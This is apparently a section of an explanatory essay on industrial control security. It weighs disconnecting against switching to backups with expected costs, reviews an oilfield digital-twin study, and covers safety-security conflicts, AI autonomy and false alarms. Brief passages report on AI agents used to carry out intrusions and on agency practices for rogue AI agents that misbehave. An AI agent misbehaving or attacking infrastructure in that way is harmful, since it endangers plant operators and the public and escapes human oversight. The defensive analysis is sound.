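People who favour acting first have reasonable replies to most of these objections. Engineers can store logs on a separate machine so that a restart doesn't erase them, and they can use protective devices that don't share a network. A needless shutdown is usually much less harmful than an explosion, even if an attacker wanted the shutdown. This last reply is weaker if the attacker can force a shutdown every day or stop many plants at once. Operators would then have to find the cause, because shutting down each time would only help the attacker.

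### A decision with invented costs

Suppose an anomaly affects a plant's control computer, and the operator has two options. Switching to the backup computer leads to a loss of 1 if the cause is a fault, but 100 if it is an attack, because the intruder can reach the backup too. Disconnecting the plant from the network and running it manually leads to a loss of 10 whatever the cause.

If p is the probability of an attack, the average cost of switching to the backup is

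1 × (1 − p) + 100 × p = 1 + 99p

This is more than 10 when p exceeds 9/99, or about 9%. The table applies the formula to the earlier base-rate example, in which 2% of anomalies are attacks and an "attack" label is right 28% of the time.

| What the operator knows | Probability of attack | Average cost of using the backup | Cost of disconnecting | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| classifier says "fault" | 0.1% | 1.1 | 10 | backup |
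| there is an anomaly | 2% | 3.0 | 10 | backup |
| break-even point | 9.1% | 10 | 10 | equal |
| classifier says "attack" | 28% | 28.7 | 10 | disconnecting |

A fault is still the most likely cause after an "attack" label, but disconnecting costs about a third as much as using the backup. The operator can therefore be right to disconnect the plant long before the diagnosis is certain, even if the cause turns out to be a fault.

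The threshold depends heavily on the costs. If running the plant manually cost 50, disconnecting would be cheaper only above about 49%. If an attack on the backup cost 1,000, the threshold would fall to 0.9%. Manual operation may well become more expensive the longer it lasts. The OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argues that the ability to keep operating should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition cites a survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organizations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

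The same numbers can be used to calculate the value of a diagnosis. With a 28% probability of attack, an operator who instantly learned the true cause would use the backup 72% of the time and disconnect 28% of the time, for an average loss of 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 10 = 3.5. Without the diagnosis, the best option has an average loss of 10. If each minute of waiting added 1 to the loss, a four-minute diagnosis would be worth the wait, with a total of 7.5, but a seven-minute diagnosis would bring the total to 10.5, which is worse than acting immediately.

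Operators can often do better by disconnecting immediately and diagnosing afterwards. Suppose the cost of 10 represents ten hours of manual operation at 1 an hour, and the diagnosis takes two hours. If the cause is a fault, the operator then switches to the backup, for a total cost of 3. If it is an attack, the plant stays disconnected for the full ten hours, at a cost of 10. The average cost is about 5, half the cost of staying disconnected whatever the cause. This approach works because disconnecting is easy to reverse. It also assumes that disconnecting stops the attack, which it wouldn't if the malware were already inside the controllers.

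### The same choice in a simulated oilfield

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed (2026), in *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins*, tested a similar decision in a simulation of four oil wells with 15 instruments. A reading could go wrong because an instrument was wearing out, because of heat or dust, or because someone was falsifying it. A model of the wells' physics predicted the readings, and a classifier used the differences between the predicted and actual readings to estimate the probability of each cause.

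The classifier's alarm went off a median of 1.7 hours after an attack began, compared with 7.3 hours for a fault. But at the time of the alarm, it correctly identified only 42% of attacks, because the early evidence resembled that of a fault. Six hours later, it correctly identified 73%. Its accuracy on faults rose only from 74% to 79%.

The researchers assigned a cost to each response. Sending a maintenance crew costs 1 for a fault but 50 for an attack, because the attack continues. Escalating to the security team costs 8 for a fault and 2 for an attack. An analyst's review costs 3 for a fault and an average of 6 for an attack, assuming the analyst recognizes 95% of attacks. If faults and attacks were the only possible causes, maintenance would have the lowest expected cost when the probability of an attack is below about 4%, review between about 4% and 56%, and escalation above about 56%.

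The table shows the average cost per 72-hour simulation, with two different assumptions about how common attacks are.

| Policy | Attacks in 25% of simulations | Attacks in 2% of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the likeliest cause | 8.80 | 1.34 |
| Escalate every alarm | 4.28 | 1.59 |
| Choose the response with the lowest expected cost | 3.74 | 0.95 |
| The same, with analyst review as an option | 3.18 | 0.81 |
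| The same, with review, decided six hours after the alarm | 2.56 | 0.74 |

When attacks are common, acting on the likeliest cause costs about twice as much as escalating every alarm, because the classifier mistakes most attacks for something harmless. When attacks are rare, escalating every alarm is the more costly of the two. Weighing the costs does better than either policy in both cases, but when attacks are common, its advantage over escalating every alarm is small and could be due to chance.

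Waiting six hours looks best in both columns, but the simulation doesn't count the damage an attack does in the meantime. Aljumaily and colleagues calculate that deciding immediately is better if an ongoing attack does more than about 0.23 to 0.50 units of damage an hour. Their model assigns 60 units to an ignored attack. If that damage accumulated evenly, waiting would be better only for attacks that took more than about five to eleven days to do all of it, and many attacks on machinery would be much faster.

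The costs are illustrative, and the simulation makes some faults and attacks almost identical by design. The method also did poorly against an attacker who knew the physical model. The alarm sounded in only 45% of these attacks, and the classifier almost never identified an attack as the cause when it sounded. Aljumaily and colleagues suggest raising the alarm quickly and treating the early diagnosis as provisional.

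*Fail-Safe*, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, proposes a warning that can come even before an attack is detectable. Its program calculates in advance the worst that an attacker could do to a physical system within a set period without setting off the ordinary alarm. It then finds the states in which the system would stay safe for that period even under such an attack, and gives a "yellow" alert if the system leaves them. A "red" alert means that the ordinary detector has found an attack, which leaves less time to respond. A yellow alert shows only that the system is vulnerable, so it would suit minor precautions, such as slowing a vehicle, better than a shutdown.

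### Safety and security teams

Choosing a response requires knowledge that companies often split between two teams. Safety engineers analyse what happens if the plant stops, while security engineers analyse what an intruder can reach. Arnaboldi calls it a mistake for the two teams not to talk to each other.

Arnaboldi, Aspinall and colleagues (2025), in *From Bouncing Break-ins to Frictional Firewalls*, use car brakes to show how separate safety and security assessments can produce requirements that conflict or can't be met together. For instance, a security team might require the brakes to reject any command without a valid digital signature, while the safety team requires them to obey every braking command within a fraction of a second. If electrical noise damages a signature, the brakes can't meet both requirements. The teams could agree that the brakes will obey an unsigned command to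 slow down gently but not one to stop hard. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, recommend starting from a principle both fields share, defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can cause harm.

Regulation has moved in this direction. Since July 2024, United Nations vehicle rules have required manufacturers in many countries to address cybersecurity throughout the life of new vehicles. But agreeing that safety and cybersecurity both matter doesn't settle which should prevail in a particular design. Neither does Arnaboldi's argument that a hazard is the same whatever its cause, because it applies only to the immediate effect on the vehicle. An attacker, unlike electrical noise, can respond to the brakes' new rule.

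### Whether speed matters more as AI decides more

The argument that faster detection matters more as AI systems take over more decisions rests on several mechanisms. The evidence for them varies, and nobody seems to have tested experimentally how much more harm each minute of delay causes when an AI system is given more autonomy.

An automated system can make far more decisions than a person before anyone notices a problem. In half an hour, a person who adjusts a valve every ten minutes based on a false reading makes three wrong adjustments, while a program that adjusts it every second makes 1,800. CISA and its partner agencies advise caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. This advice rests on expert judgement rather than measurement. The size of the decisions matters more than their number. As the calculation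 of detection deadlines showed, a controller that can only make small changes leaves more time to detect a problem, however often it acts.

Attackers are getting faster too, even against plants that use no AI. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reports a CISA alert of 30 November about tools that let AI agents carry out intrusions. According to the alert, these tools use familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but increase the speed and number of attacks. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports an earlier warning from US agencies, in August, that attackers were preparing to target Siemens industrial controllers with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The disguise could also make an attack harder to diagnose. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment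 of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that CISA recently advised containing such intrusions faster.

Greater autonomy usually also means fewer human checks. At Oldsmar, an employee saw the lye setting change and put it back within minutes, so a slow automatic alarm would have done little harm. If nobody had been watching, the same delay could have mattered much more. Relying on AI can also make staff a weaker backup. The agencies warn that staff may lose the skills to run equipment manually, and may miss a safety problem if the AI misses it. In the decision example, this would make disconnecting the plant more harmful, so the operator would have worse options as well as less time.

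The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of industrial equipment when no person is involved in the decision. A person would probably be too slow to help when one car is 20 metres behind another. A human check makes more sense for a decision such as changing the chemical dose at a water plant, where the consequences take hours to reach anyone.

Errors can also grow when a system's outputs affect its next inputs. Bulusu describes how a small error in a drone's gyroscope spreads to its estimate of its position and then to its steering, until the drone becomes unstable. An error that grows by 10% at each step is 2.6 times as large after ten steps and 117 times as large after 50, so even a short delay in detection can greatly increase the damage. But a well-designed controller uses feedback to shrink errors. Conventional equipment can produce the same kind of runaway, as it did in the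 Iberian blackout. AI makes this more likely mainly when it links processes that used to be separate. The agencies list a greater risk of cascading failure from this tighter coupling as one possible effect of unreliable AI.

Sharing one model among many machines changes the timing of failures more than their number. Suppose 1,000 pumps each have an independent 0.1% chance of failing on a given day. On average one fails each day, which a repair crew can probably handle. If all the pumps instead run one model that has a 0.1% chance each day of failing everywhere at once, the average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 pumps fail together about once every three years. The Airbus and Waymo incidents show that a single software weakness can affect thousands of machines, although those machines did not all fail at once. They also show that one correction to shared software can fix the whole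 fleet.

Together these mechanisms make the argument plausible for systems with wide authority, little supervision and strong links to other systems, but they don't support it for every AI system. A model that only recommends maintenance dates can be wrong for a week without much harm, as long as an engineer reads its recommendations.

The agencies do not appear to have revised their guidance on AI in operational technology since December 2025, but related guidance has followed. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* summarizes advice of 1 May 2026 from ASD's ACSC, the Australian cybersecurity agency, and its co-authors. The advice recommends starting AI agents on lower-risk tasks and adds that removing a low-value task altogether may be safer than giving it to an agent. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*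 (Townsend, 2026) reports ten voluntary practices from US agencies for incidents in which AI agents misbehave, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting.

### The cost of false alarms

Faster detection usually means more false alarms, and a system that acts automatically responds needlessly to each one. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm a week, and each leads to manual operation at a cost of 10. The false alarms would cost 520 a year, more than five attacks at 100 each. A plant that expected one attack in ten years would be better off with a slower monitor or a cheaper response.

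Needless responses can also be dangerous. For example, a vehicle that brakes hard for a nonexistent obstacle may cause a collision. The agencies warn that alarm errors from AI distract operators, lead to further mistakes, and could cause safety incidents as well as downtime. They advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems.

More autonomy can make false alarms more harmful, for some of the same reasons that it makes delay more harmful. If 1,000 pumps share a monitor, one faulty update could shut them all down. If staff have lost the skill to run the plant manually, every switch to manual operation becomes riskier. Designers of Simplex systems already try to limit needless switching. *Synergistic Simplex* cites an earlier Simplex design in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one so that the safe controller has to take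 over less often.

Matching the response to the strength of the evidence can reduce both risks. At the first sign of trouble, a car could increase its distance from the vehicle ahead, which does little harm if the alarm is false and gives the monitor more time if it is real. The car could slow down if the evidence grew stronger and stop only if the danger became immediate. An attacker could still trigger the early steps, but would gain much less from making a car slow down than from making it stop on a motorway.
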